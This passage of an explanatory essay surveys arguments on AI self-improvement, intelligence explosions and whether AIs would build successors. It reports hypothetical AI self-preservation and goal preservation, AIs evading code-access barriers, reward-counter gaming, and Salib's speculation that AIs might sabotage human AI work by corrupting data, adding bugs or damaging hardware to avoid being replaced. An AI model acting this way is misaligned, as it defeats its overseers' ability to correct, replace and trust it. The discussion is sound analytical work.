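Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a lineage whose generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and which multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A* each time. The gains are enormous, but the generation times have no finite sum, so there is no singularity. A second lineage gains only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but its *n*th generation takes 1/*n* to the power 1.01. Because that exponent is slightly above 1, the times have a finite sum of about 100 units, and *A* becomes infinite by then.

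Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite its own scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, in seconds. But scaffolding is a small part of what makes an AI capable, so those gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

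He finds it plausible that each loop multiplies *A* by a constant factor while the generation time falls to some minimum. Capability would first grow at the exponential rate human researchers can manage. Growth would speed up as AIs took over the work, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally flatten as improvements became scarce. The lineage with the fixed month goes through all these phases except the last.

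We could not tell from a few months of data which kind of growth was under way. Suppose an AI's capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, *A* would always remain finite, though it would be natural to extrapolate from those three months to a singularity. Ord suggests that companies might have to report their generation times, from which we could at least see how much room for acceleration was left.

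The process could still be fast, and the chain of successors long. If AIs only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. If each generation took at least a month, a lineage could go through as many as 120 generations in a decade.

### More labour is not more intelligence

In several of these models, *A* stands for computational efficiency, or how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, rather than intelligence. The models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for technological progress. In that equation, research output depends on the number of researchers, with some loss when they duplicate each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find as more are discovered. For AIs, the number of researchers is the stock of computers multiplied by efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AIs,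 which then look for further gains in efficiency.

Ord calls this a labour explosion. It could be spectacular even if every AI stayed as intelligent as the first. He suggests treating such models as a lower limit, because AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so when it was worthwhile. But there would still be no model of the intelligence explosion itself.

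The best-known estimate of whether the labour explosion would happen is in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, from the research organisation Forethought. It considers a case in which AIs can do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Its toy model starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, which doubles the number of AIs the hardware can run. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the later doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Continued forever, that series adds up to only eight months, so the model has a singularity. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

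Forethought sums this up in a number, *r* (not the *r* in Ord's equation), which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The research group Epoch's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates in related fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. After allowing for kinds of improvement that these figures miss, Forethought guessed that *r* was between about 1 and 4.

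It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2. The historical figures come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year and could run more and larger experiments. On fixed hardware they might have found less.

If research effort rises in step with efficiency, Forethought's *r* corresponds to an exponent of 2 − 1/*r* in Ord's equation. Its low guess of 0.5 gives an exponent of 0, or linear growth. Its high guess of 2 gives an exponent of 1.5, which leads to a singularity, at least in theory. Forethought considers acceleration "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research at about 1, almost exactly on the dividing line.

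Progress could be fast even if each doubling took longer than the last. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making a roughly thirtyfold improvement in ten months.

Forethought also recognises that training time could slow the process, but says AIs could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Forethought suggests that training times could approach zero as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last. But runs can keep getting shorter without approaching zero. If they take eight weeks, then six, then five, then four and a half, with each reduction half the previous one, they never get below four weeks.

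Forethought's calculation includes gains in capability, but it counts software as having "doubled" when an improvement raises the AIs' total output as much as doubling their efficiency would. A smarter AI therefore counts as several ordinary ones. This is reasonable for predicting the pace of research, but it hides the difference between having smarter AIs and having more ordinary ones, which is the difference that matters for advancement.

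*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later analysis, treats the number, speed and quality of AI researchers separately. In one of its scenarios, 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, are replaced by 30 million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. The number rises a thousandfold and the speed only fourfold. The gap in quality between each new AI and a top human expert is about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. The paper expresses little confidence in the exact figures. The scenario is still useful because its growth comes much more from adding researchers than from speeding them up, and the gain in quality has to be stated separately.

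### Inside and outside a faster world

Hutter asks how better computers would affect a society of AIs in a virtual world, and the answer depends on which part of that world they speed up.

If the AIs and their surroundings speed up equally, their conversations, inventions and quarrels follow in the same order and seem to take just as long as before. They notice the change only if they can see the outside world, which seems to slow down. If speed rose as in Yudkowsky's series, they would live through an endless future in a few of our years, and the outside world would seem to come to a halt. Hutter says the people they saw there would appear slower "but not dumber".

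If the AI speeds up but the world around it does not, it has more time to think between observations. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, up to a point. But the AI also receives less new information for each hour of thought. An AI waiting 43 subjective years for a chip is an extreme case. It can keep reasoning about its last results, but eventually it will have drawn every useful conclusion from them.

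If the world speeds up but the AI does not, the AI gets more information for each decision but has less chance to reason about it. Hutter compares this to slow colleagues suddenly starting to answer immediately. You would get more done without becoming any cleverer, though your decisions might improve because you would know more. This improvement has a limit too, because nobody can use more information than they have time to process.

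Extra computing power could also run more AIs at the old speed. No individual AI would then think faster, and Hutter argues that each one's intelligence would stay bounded because its share of computing power would. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But it isn't clear that intelligence would keep rising as the group grew without limit, and Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make more intelligent decisions.

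Outside observers could at first record the virtual world and play it back slowly, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their equipment would be too slow to keep up. A society with good reasons to save memory would also compress its data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter therefore doubts that outsiders would still associate what they saw with intelligence. He asks in what sense an intelligence explosion would have happened if the participants noticed nothing unusual and the observers saw only noise.

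Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources is implausible, even with better algorithms. Forethought considers this decently likely. It can point to measurements showing that algorithms have become much more efficient year after year, while Hutter gives no estimate of how far they could improve. But these measurements mostly show that a given level of performance needs less and less computing power, which is compatible with his view that a fixed amount of computing power can produce only limited intelligence.

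### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

If there is a most intelligent possible way to behave, a lineage of AIs can keep getting faster after it has stopped getting better. Hutter starts with a world that contains nothing but games of tic-tac-toe. The game has a perfect strategy, which simple programs can learn by playing against themselves. Once an AI has learned it, a successor a million times as fast will play the same moves and spend most of its time waiting for its opponent.

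Chess also has a perfect strategy in principle. A player could find it by following every possible line to the end of the game, but there are far too many lines for any computer we could build. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play indefinitely without reaching it.

The measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter developed from their definition has a ceiling of the same kind. It gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, based on its expected performance averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, since it would need infinite computing power, but real agents could get closer and closer to it.

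Changing the scale can turn a bounded intelligence score into one that rises to infinity, even though the agents and everything they do stay the same. If *I* is a score between 0 and 1, the new score could be 1/(1 − *I*). An agent that scores 0.9 on the old scale then scores 10, one that scores 0.99 scores 100, and one that scores 0.999 scores 1,000. As the old score approaches 1, the new score goes to infinity.

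Hutter considers the original scale more natural for chess, where going from 0.998 to 0.999 is a tiny improvement even though it doubles the score on the new scale. He adds that among agents close to perfection, the slightly better one might still win every time, as the slightly faster runner does.

The same formula appears in ordinary engineering, where the average number of tasks per failure is 1/(1 − reliability). A system that succeeds at 99 per cent of its tasks fails about once in a hundred, and one at 99.9 per cent about once in a thousand. Ord points out that this number becomes infinite when a system becomes perfectly reliable, which is welcome but not mysterious. He thinks METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on the length of the tasks an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite for an AI that never failed at routine computer work but was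 still worse than a person at learning from a few examples.

Hutter admits he can't rule out that people are already close to the highest possible intelligence. If we were, outsiders with good enough recordings could still follow what the AIs were doing, since the AIs would be little more than fast, well-informed versions of us. Ord adds that a lineage of AIs might stop well short of that limit. It might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or get stuck because of a flaw in the AI that started it.

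### Whether speed can buy quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a system might greatly surpass us. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. At a millionfold speed-up, a subjective year would pass in about 30 seconds, according to doc.surf's *Technological singularity*. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* mentions the reverse case, an artificial mind equal to ours but very slow, which he considers far-fetched.

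Hutter distinguishes the quality of intelligence from its speed by pointing out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without thinking faster. A worm that thought a million times as fast would probably get no closer to learning algebra.

A fast enough mind can find by trial and error what a better mind would see immediately. A mechanical procedure could play perfect chess without any insight, given an impossible amount of time. AIXI is also a fixed procedure, and with infinite computing power it would be the most intelligent agent possible. So with the right procedure, enough speed can in principle make up for any lack of quality.

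It usually takes a very large increase in speed to get a modest improvement in quality. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line would need to be over a thousand times as fast to look two moves further ahead, one by each player. Or suppose an AI designs its successor by generating designs at random and keeping the best, and the quality of the designs follows a bell curve. The best of a thousand designs will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. An AI a thousand times as fast could generate a million designs in the same time, but the best of those will be only about 4.9 standard deviations above the average.

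The AI also has to recognise the best design when it finds it. The rules of chess settle who has won, but somebody has to build and test a new AI to find out whether it is any good, and that again takes the month that nobody can shorten. Ord says current methods work best where a program can check the answers automatically. Where it can't, he thinks even unlimited computing power might not be enough. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mostly through poor judgement, so running them faster would not have made their papers any better.

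Search could also do better than these examples suggest, partly because a discovery only has to be made once. If a fast but unremarkable AI stumbles on a better way to learn, all of its successors can start from there, and the next search begins with better designs. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff added that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity should be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to each other.

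A speed explosion could well turn into an intelligence explosion, but only if the AIs make particular discoveries. Until they do, or if there are no such discoveries to make, each generation is only faster than the last.

### What a faster lineage could value

A faster successor, like a smarter one, would be useful to an AI with almost any goal. An AI that valued advancement as an end would value speed only as a means, because a lineage of copies that are faster but no better doesn't advance. The AI might still build such copies in the hope that they would discover something.

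Suppose an AI could build either a successor that makes the same choices it does, but a thousand times as fast, or one that runs at the old speed but understands things the AI never could. If the AI valued only advancement, it would choose the second, unless it expected the first to lead to something better still. A paperclip maximizer would choose whichever made more paperclips. An outside observer could find it hard to tell these two AIs apart if speed and intelligence rose together over the generations. Figures for chips installed or hours of work done by agents would not help.

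An AI could value speed for its own sake, just as a person can love money for its own sake. But it would then be valuing fast computation, regardless of what was being computed. A machine that only added one to a number, as fast as physics allowed, would satisfy that value as well as a machine that did science. Hutter expects competition to favour AIs that want computing resources, which is another reason for a lineage to pursue speed without any interest in intelligence.

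If intelligence has a ceiling, the same thing could happen to a lineage that had been advancing all along. Hutter notes that near the top of any bounded game, players can differ only in speed and information. An AI near the ceiling that valued advancement could keep building faster successors forever without achieving the advancement it valued.

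## Wanting a better successor as a means

People usually fill the gap in Good's argument by saying that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to build a better AI. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, starts with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

Like Legg and Hutter, Omohundro ties intelligence to achieving a goal, whatever the goal is. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. If a chess-playing robot finds a better way of learning, it benefits in every later game, whereas a good move helps it win only one. Because the benefit lasts, even a small improvement can be worth a lot of effort. The same reasoning applies to systems with other goals.

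The harm from a bad change would also last. If the robot slightly altered its goal by mistake, it might behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and then, through a mutation or malicious suggestion, acquires the goal of burning them. He therefore expects AIs to think hard before modifying themselves and to study how they work. He also expects them to make their goals explicit, since later versions will modify themselves too and need to know what those changes are for.

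He doubts that engineers could prevent this by denying an AI access to its own code. The AI would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, and might build a separate agent to do the computations it could not do itself. So an AI with a reason to improve itself also has a reason to build a successor, at least when that is easier.

Bostrom generalized the argument four years later. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. Another is goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future.

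Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a goal may matter more than surviving. An AI that can copy itself or move between machines need not care much about any particular body or program, and survival might in large part mean that its goal continues. A paperclip maximizer could then regard a very different AI as its own continuation if that AI also maximized paperclips.

### Where the reason runs out

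Bostrom allows many exceptions to the idea that agents will seek cognitive enhancement as a means to their goals. Gaining intelligence takes time, effort and storage, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little of its own. An agent might also want to remain ignorant of certain things, or find that ignorance helps it in dealing with others. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent has the strongest reason to enhance itself if it has a more or less unbounded goal and could become the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the whole future.

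Goal preservation also has exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that partners who can inspect its goals will trust it. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, describes a harsher version in which an agent makes itself value revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and reveals this to others as a deterrent. An agent might delete part of its goals if storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. It might also have a goal about its own goals, as a person might want to become compassionate. People who decide to have a child sometimes expect to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly value the prospect yet.

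These exceptions leave one way for an AI to acquire advancement as a final goal. If other AIs would cooperate only with a partner committed to making better successors, a paperclip maximizer might adopt that commitment as a final goal because it would get more paperclips that way. But somebody would have to reward the change, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gives a reason to expect that.

Otherwise, their argument supports only the instrumental reading of the question. It starts with an agent that wants something else and derives from that a reason to want intelligence. The reason disappears when more intelligence stops being useful. An AI that valued advancement as an end would keep getting smarter even if, like the sea squirt once it settles on a rock, it had no further use for intelligence.

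Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" for these tendencies, because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive. Land, by contrast, holds that such drives are the real ends, but he needs a separate argument for this.

### When the successor might want something else

A better successor helps its builder only if it works for the builder's goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can build a successor *k* times as capable as itself, which will keep the goal with probability *p*. If the successor keeps the goal, it will make *k* paperclips for every one the builder would have made. If it loses the goal, it will take over the builder's resources and make none. On average, the builder gets *p* × *k* paperclips for each one it gives up, so it should build the successor if *p* × *k* is greater than 1.

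If the successor would be three times as capable (*k* = 3), the paperclip maximizer should build it only if the probability *p* that it would also want paperclips is more than one third. At *p* = 0.3 the average return is only 0.9, so the maximizer should decline. An AI that valued advancement itself would build the successor whenever *k* was greater than 1, because the successor would be more capable whatever it wanted.

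In this case an observer could tell the two AIs apart, but only by knowing what they believed about *p*. A paperclip maximizer that wrongly thought *p* was 0.9 would also build the successor.

An AI that wanted its lineage to keep advancing would have some reason to care what its successor valued, since a successor with other interests might stop building better AIs. But it would lose less from a change in values than the paperclip maximizer would. A successor that wanted only to collect stamps would make no paperclips, but it would often have its own reasons to build something smarter.

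The rule is a considerable simplification. A successor that lost the goal might still make some paperclips. If it made a fifth as many as the builder would have, the average return in the example would be 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.04, and the maximizer should build. The successor could also reduce the number of paperclips, for instance by melting down existing ones. If building the successor uses a quarter of the builder's resources, *p* × *k* has to exceed 4/3.

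Under the rule, a gamble is also as good as a certain outcome with the same average. Suppose each successor in a chain is 1.5 times as capable as its builder and keeps the goal with probability 0.9. Then *p* × *k* is 1.35, so every AI that still wants paperclips should build a successor. After ten generations the expected output is about 20 times what the first AI could have made, but the chance that the lineage has kept the goal throughout is only 35 per cent. An AI that wanted to be fairly sure of getting some paperclips would have stopped much earlier.

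An AI could also put off building a successor. If it declined at *p* = 0.3, it could spend a year learning how to pass on its goal, then build once *p* reached 0.6.

### Why an AI might expect to lose its goal

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that an AI would often fail to pass on its goal by copying the goal's code into its successor, even though having a goal in code might seem to give it an advantage over people. He imagines an AI whose objective function, the formula that scores it during training, gives it credit for each paperclip it makes. If it trains a successor with a copy of the formula, the successor gets credit only for its own paperclips, so the first AI has created a more capable competitor for the same metal.

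An AI could train its successor on the same score it was trained on, but training an AI on a score doesn't guarantee that the AI will want what the score measures. An AI that was rewarded for making paperclips, and made them by bending wire, might come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same score, might find that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. The first AI couldn't simply copy its own goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

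Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and they have observed it in small experiments. In one that Salib describes, they trained an AI in a virtual world containing keys and locked chests. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training worlds always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

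This is evidence that a score can be an unreliable way to give an AI a goal, which matters if an AI builds its successor by the same method. But the experiment didn't involve trying to pass a goal from one AI to another, and its result doesn't provide a value for *p*. A builder that understood its own workings might do much better by deliberate design.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans reaches a similar conclusion without relying on how training works. He models an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak, and a paperclip AI starts with no strength. He assumes that the AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain strength it needs one whose goal is to accumulate power.

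In this model, a creator has a control problem if three conditions hold:

1. The new AI's interests differ from the creator's.
2. The new AI wants more resources than the creator and everyone weaker hold between them.
3. The new AI is stronger than the creator.

The paperclip AI therefore never switches on the power specialist, which would take its resources and spend them all on gaining more power, leaving none for paperclips. Requiring the specialist to hand over whatever it didn't need would not help, because nothing would be left.

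Gans's AI refuses to create a more powerful successor, but it keeps building better research specialists. These can't take anything by force, so it can withhold resources from them, and they have the same reason it has for not creating an AI that specialises in power. Unless more intelligent AIs are also more powerful, his model gives no reason to expect AIs to limit advancement.

An AI clever enough to redesign factories may well also work out how to seize one, in which case the research AIs would not be safe to switch on either. Gans also leaves open whether a single AI could learn and change while committing itself to its original goal. If it could, it would no longer need a separate specialist and would have no reason to refuse. Salib considers Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them.

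### Whether the AI would notice in time

An AI will hesitate to build a successor only if it recognises the danger before it is able to build one. Salib thinks it probably will, because recognising the danger requires understanding that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, the AI would need both that understanding and an advanced command of machine learning.

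Solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends, should be even harder than making AI more capable, because there seem to be many more ways to make a capable AI than to make one with a particular goal. Salib finds the same order of difficulty among people. Most can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

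Salib predicts that progress will level off once AIs are roughly as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way", and that AIs will wait to improve themselves further until they have solved alignment. He first posted the paper in May 2023. The great improvement in models since then doesn't refute his prediction, because people have been deciding whether to build better ones.

Salib's argument is about AIs that decide whether to improve themselves in pursuit of their own goals, not about tools such as the agents that now help AI companies build new models. If such tools can advance AI through many generations before AIs start making that decision, the AIs' hesitation may come too late to make much difference.

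### Trusting a mind you cannot predict

Even if an AI could copy its goal perfectly, it would have to trust its successor to pursue that goal well. It couldn't base that trust on predicting everything the successor would do, since that would require being at least as clever as the successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for trusting a smarter future self to pursue your goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do.

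Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for AIs that rely on mathematical proof. They wanted a way for agents to "tile", which *Tiling Agents* explains as an agent making a similar or slightly better version of itself that then does the same. The difficulty is ensuring that later agents still have goals like the original's.

Imagine a builder that acts only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe for its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, so it has to reason in general terms:

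1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the axioms prove is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The builder has to prove the second step from the axioms it already relies on, and a theorem by the logician Löb prevents this. For any reasonably strong set of axioms, if they prove the sentence "if statement S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S. If the builder could prove this sentence for every statement, it could prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1 and that every possible action is safe, which would make its proofs worthless. So a builder with consistent axioms can't prove in general that whatever those axioms prove is true.

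The builder could trust a successor that used weaker axioms if it could prove from its own stronger axioms that the weaker ones were reliable. But if every generation did this, each could prove less than the last.

Simply trusting the successor doesn't work either. *Embedded Agency* describes a procrastination paradox, in which agents put off a task forever because they trust, without reason, that their future selves will do it. A paperclip maximizer with this fault would leave making paperclips to its successor, which would leave it to the next one, and so on. If each successor was smarter than the last, the lineage would keep advancing without ever making a paperclip. An outside observer could easily conclude that it valued advancement for its own sake.

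Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proof, but an AI can act without proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It also sketches basic results on when agents that choose the action with the best average outcome keep their properties over time. Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and presents two that avoid it.

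An AI that used the *p* × *k* rule would already be reasoning with probabilities. Löb's theorem may prevent it from proving that *p* is 1, but doesn't by itself stop *p* from being 0.99.

### Testing a successor

A builder might try to raise *p* by testing possible successors and rejecting the bad ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check that always reaches an answer can approve every genuine improvement and nothing else for all possible programs. The proof uses a candidate that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way.

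Random choices don't avoid this problem. Keeping the check secret makes such a candidate harder to construct, but the check would still give the wrong result for it.

This is a worst-case result, and Moser and colleagues don't claim that useful checks are impossible. A builder could demand a proof that each successor was better. If its proof system was sound, the builder would never approve a bad successor, but it would miss infinitely many good ones. The builder could also limit the number of candidates and the time for each test. It could then reliably find a candidate that did better on the limited test, if there was one.

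But a successor can do better on a time-limited test while getting worse overall, even if nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose there are ten tasks and the first AI can do all of them, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Its successor does one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, so it scores 1. The next does two quickly, six slowly and two not at all, so it scores 2. If this continues, after five rounds the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the AI can do has fallen from ten to five. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

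An AI that valued advancement could make the same mistake and build a lineage whose scores kept rising while its real ability fell. It would be wrong about *k*, whatever the value of *p*. An AI that valued the score itself would have a different problem. Omohundro notes that a chess robot whose goal was to increase the number in its win counter could change the number without playing chess. An AI that valued a rising intelligence score could likewise change the score without building a smarter successor.

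The builder could also look for designs that are easier to understand. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, raises the possibility that AIs could learn to understand and edit their own weights (the numbers set by training) or discover how to make a much more comprehensible kind of AI. Either would considerably weaken Salib's argument, which depends on the builder being unable to find its own goal and pass it on.

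### Copies, small steps and rivals

Perhaps the simplest way for an AI to preserve its goal would be to make exact copies of itself. Salib objects that the goal might refer to the AI that holds it. If an AI wants to be the one bending as much metal as possible, its copy will want to do the bending itself, and the two will compete. He expects such goals to be common, because training has to reward an AI mostly for what it does, not for what happens anywhere in the world. Large groups of copies might also behave in ways that none of the copies wanted, as corporations and governments do.

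Salib considers faster hardware a relatively safe form of self-improvement, though he thinks an AI running at very high speed might still develop new goals. To get the hardware, the AI might also have to do something people could notice and stop, such as building a chip factory.

Copying and speeding up are safer largely because they don't change the quality of the AI's thinking. An AI worried about its goal might therefore choose them over advancement. But it could then use the extra labour to work on alignment, and advance later when *p* was higher.

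A builder might also advance in small steps, but this helps only if the risk of losing the goal shrinks enough along with the step. If each successor is 1.1 times as capable as its builder, twelve steps multiply capability by about 3.1. If the goal has a 0.99 probability of surviving each step, it has a 0.89 probability of surviving all twelve. A builder that declined a single threefold jump at *p* = 0.3 should accept this series. But if the probability is only 0.9 per step, the builder shouldn't take even one, because *p* × *k* is 0.99, which is less than 1.

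The builder could try to stop and go back if it noticed its goals changing. Salib replies that a successor whose goals had already drifted would want to keep its new goals, and so would not want to revert. The AI might not notice the drift in time unless it could monitor the relevant parts of itself.

Rivals could give an AI a reason to build a successor even when *p* is low. The rule compares building with carrying on undisturbed. Suppose instead that a rival will build its own successor and take four fifths of the AI's resources unless the AI builds first. Declining is now worth 0.2 instead of 1. With *k* = 3, building is the better choice if *p* is above about 0.07. A paperclip maximizer that refused to build at *p* = 0.3 when it had no rival should now build, even though it values advancement no more than before.

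Salib thinks AIs might avoid such an arms race more easily than people can. They might be able to show one another their code, and exact copies could infer one another's plans. Only a few AIs might be capable of self-improvement at first, which could also help. He suggests that the race may have two stable outcomes, one in which everybody builds more capable AIs for protection and one in which nobody does. The AIs would then need to trust one another enough to reach the second.

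People could still upset this arrangement by building better AIs. Salib speculates that the AIs might try to prevent it by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. They would have an extra motive because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. But a small group of AIs would have to keep up the sabotage while people continued to make new AIs, and any AI that valued advancement as an end would have little reason to join. A lineage that held back while others built could also lose its share of computing resources, even if it had good reasons for holding back.

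## The argument that intelligence becomes its own end

Omohundro and Bostrom treat more intelligence as something an AI would want as a means to its goals. Nick Land accepts their list of useful means, which also includes self-preservation, efficiency and resources, but he thinks these are the only real ends. If he is right, a lineage of paperclip maximizers would stop wanting paperclips as it grew more intelligent and come to want intelligence for its own sake.

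Land made this argument in short posts on his blog, *Outside in*. "Against Orthogonality" is aimed at people such as Michael Anissimov, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who saw intelligence as a tool for values that come from somewhere else. "Will-to-Think" answers a blogger, Nyan, who had asked separately whether an unconstrained intelligence explosion was possible, feasible and desirable. In "Stupid Monsters", Land asks whether a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could really exist. The blogger Malcolm Pollack and his readers discussed the first two posts in May 2017, under *Of Machines and Monkeys*. In *Book review*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2024) examined all three as they appear in a collected edition.

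Much of the blog is about neoreaction, a political movement hostile to democracy. The argument about AI needs only one part of Land's outlook, his belief that selection has produced everything of value and that no mind, human or artificial, escapes it. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. The so-called instrumental drives are the only ends that nature has produced.
2. A mind can question its goals only by thinking about them, and to do that it must already want to think.
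3. An intelligence devoted to improving itself outcompetes one devoted to anything else.
4. So advanced intelligences will come to want greater intelligence as an end.

### Means that turn into ends

*Of Machines and Monkeys* reproduces a passage in which Land writes, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy is the overgrowth of an organ. Curiosity, for example, presumably spread among our ancestors because it helped them find food and avoid danger, and some of their descendants now study distant galaxies out of curiosity alone. A miser's love of money is a similar overgrowth within a single lifetime.

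Pollack finds this plausible as history. If nature is all there is, he says, love, justice and loyalty are adaptations that helped spread our genes. Land adds that nobody has any prospect of finding purposes outside nature, and Pollack objects that Land can't know this. He also has a reply that doesn't depend on anything supernatural. If nature gives us no purpose we are bound to accept, he is free to choose his own, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies.

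Pollack's reply works because knowing where a goal came from doesn't settle whether to keep it. A mother who learns that parental love evolved because it helped genes to spread doesn't gain a reason to love genes instead of her child. Likewise, an AI that traced its goal to an accident of training wouldn't gain a reason to replace that goal.

The first premise also allows the goals that Land wants to rule out. People want paperclips as a means of holding papers together, so an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have an overgrown instrumental value, as the premise requires. Money, status and tidiness could also turn from means into ends, so Land needs a reason to single out intelligence.

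*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that intelligence becomes its own end because it improves every other means. This makes intelligence unusually useful, but money is also useful for nearly everything in a market economy, and most people do not value money for its own sake.

In "Stupid Monsters", according to Taylor, Land argues that evolution failed to make people care about spreading their genes, and that Moses had little more success in getting people to keep his commandments in the long run. Land concludes that a powerful mind can't remain the slave of a goal imposed from outside. He also thinks this explains why large brains didn't appear in the biological record until a few million years ago. A reader who discussed the post in 2026 had a simpler explanation, which is that brains use a lot of energy and a bigger one may bring little benefit to an animal that can't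 learn much from others.

Yudkowsky also cites evolution's failure to give people the goal of spreading their genes, but as evidence that people will find it hard to give an AI the goal they intend. Land's argument needs a further step, because a mind can fail to adopt a goal without valuing intelligence instead. People who don't care about spreading their genes have taken up religion, football, gardening and many other things.

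### What a decision to think commits an agent to

Land's second premise is about what he calls the will to think. Thinking takes effort, so a mind with no motive to think would not do any. Someone who doubts whether the will to think should govern them is already following it if they consider the question carefully, and has no argument to offer if they refuse. Land concludes that only those who accept the will to think can think their position through without undermining it.

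This does show that anybody who deliberates wants to think, at least on that occasion, but not that they want to think more than they want anything else. A traveller who studies a map to decide whether a trip is worthwhile evidently wants to read the map, but may then put it away and stay at home. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer could, without contradiction, consider whether further thought would lead to more paperclips, conclude that it wouldn't, and stop thinking.

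Land's best-known example is a variation on an older story in which somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he opposes killing and can predict what he would do after taking the pill. The story illustrates why an agent would normally protect its goals.

Land thinks the original thought experiment is too easy because Gandhi knows what the pill will do. In his version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it may also change his values in ways he can't foresee, since he would need the extra intelligence to follow the reasoning that changed them. Land equates wanting this pill with having the will to think. Taylor quotes the question that Land believes settles the matter: "Is there anything we trust above intelligence". Land holds that any answer except "no" contradicts itself and that nobody could live by it for long.

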